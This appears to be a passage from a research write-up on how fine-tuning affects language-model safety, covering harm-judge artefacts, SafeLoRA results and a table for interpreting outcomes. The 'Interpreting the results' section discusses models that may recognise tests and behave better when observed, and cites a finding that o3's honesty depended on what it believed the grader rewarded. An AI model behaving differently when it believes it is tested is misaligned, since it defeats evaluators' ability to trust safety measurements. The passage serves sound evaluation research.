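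Accuracy usually kept rising during training, while harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then less common. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as when they started, and only the smallest model was less safe. A developer who tested after one pass could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tested after five. The researchers do not know why safety recovered.

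The table shows the share of answers judged harmful, using the most accurate checkpoint for each combination:

| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

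The largest increases in answers labelled unsafe are misleading. Training on ARC and BoolQ taught some models to answer everything with a single letter or word, including questions about crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a reply of "C" would not help anyone commit a crime. The models had lost the ability to write a sensible answer, and Llama Guard's labels made this look like a loss of safety.

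This problem may account for most of the apparent harm in the table. Under a simple test that treats the results as independent and corrects for 16 comparisons, four of the increases are too large to be chance, those for the two Llama models after BoolQ and the two Qwen models after ARC. In all four cases, the model had trained on very short answers. None of the increases after GSM8K or Science10k is large enough to rule out chance.

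Even when the answers made sense, the conclusion could depend on the questions and the judge. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model gave fewer harmful answers to SORRY-Bench questions but more to BeaverTails-Intent questions. For models trained on general instructions, the researchers compared Llama Guard with a judge that recorded whether a model complied with the request. Between the first and fifth training passes, the smallest model complied more often, but fewer of its answers were harmful according to Llama Guard. The two judges measure different things, since a model can comply with a dangerous request by giving safe, general advice.

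The researchers also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the add-on after training to preserve safety. It usually lowered the Llama models' harm scores but made them less accurate, while one Qwen model became both safer and better at GSM8K. For one set of results, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest harm score and reported that score. This selection probably makes SafeLoRA look somewhat safer than it is, just as selection made Hu and Tang's instructions look too good.

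The study shows why an experiment on a rising bar should test whether the answers make sense, although none of the study's own training used a rising bar. It also supports using several sets of questions and more than one judge. If a judge gives a numerical score, the researcher can check whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off. Africa and Mani did this with about 500,000 answers. At each of five cut-offs, training reduced one kind of bad behaviour in at least 96% of runs, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

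Testers should keep results for different kinds of harm separate. In nearly half of Africa and Mani's runs, the fault they had planted became rarer while compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT increased. In one appendix passage, they read the StrongREJECT scale backwards and count the increase as an improvement in safety, though they interpret it correctly in the main text.

### Interpreting the results

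A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers can put the same harmful requests into both an obvious test and a realistic task. Using only the obvious test could hide a difference between models. Suppose the fixed-bar and rising-bar models both refuse 98% of requests in the obvious test, but in the realistic task the fixed-bar model refuses 96% and the rising-bar model refuses 85%.

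The rising-bar model might recognise tests, or it might have become worse at noticing harm in a complicated task. Adding a note to the realistic tasks that says they are tests would help separate these explanations. If the note restores most of the refusals, the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in o3, whose honesty late in training depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

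The table shows how to interpret the main patterns, assuming enough prompts and seeds to rule out chance:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Safety falls equally in every trained run, including the one with random acceptance | Further training weakens safety, whether or not it selects for performance |
| Safety falls equally with the rising and fixed bars, but not with random acceptance | Selecting for performance weakens safety, and raising the bar adds little |
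| Safety falls more with the rising bar at equal steps, but not at equal capability | The rising bar speeds up a loss that comes with higher capability |
| Safety falls more with the rising bar at both equal steps and equal capability | Raising the bar has an extra cost to safety |
| Safety falls as much with the high fixed bar as with the rising bar | The strictness of the bar matters more than the gradual rise |
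| Refusals of plain requests stay level, but attacks succeed more often | The safety margin is shrinking |
| Harm scores rise as answers become incoherent, or only one judge reports a rise | The measurement may be wrong, so people should read the answers |
| Refusals stay level in obvious tests but fall in realistic tasks | The model may recognise tests, or it may miss harm in realistic settings |
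| The runs do not differ clearly, but the uncertainty includes a serious loss | The experiment is inconclusive |
| The runs do not differ clearly, and the uncertainty rules out a serious loss | Raising this bar did little or no harm to the kinds of safety tested |
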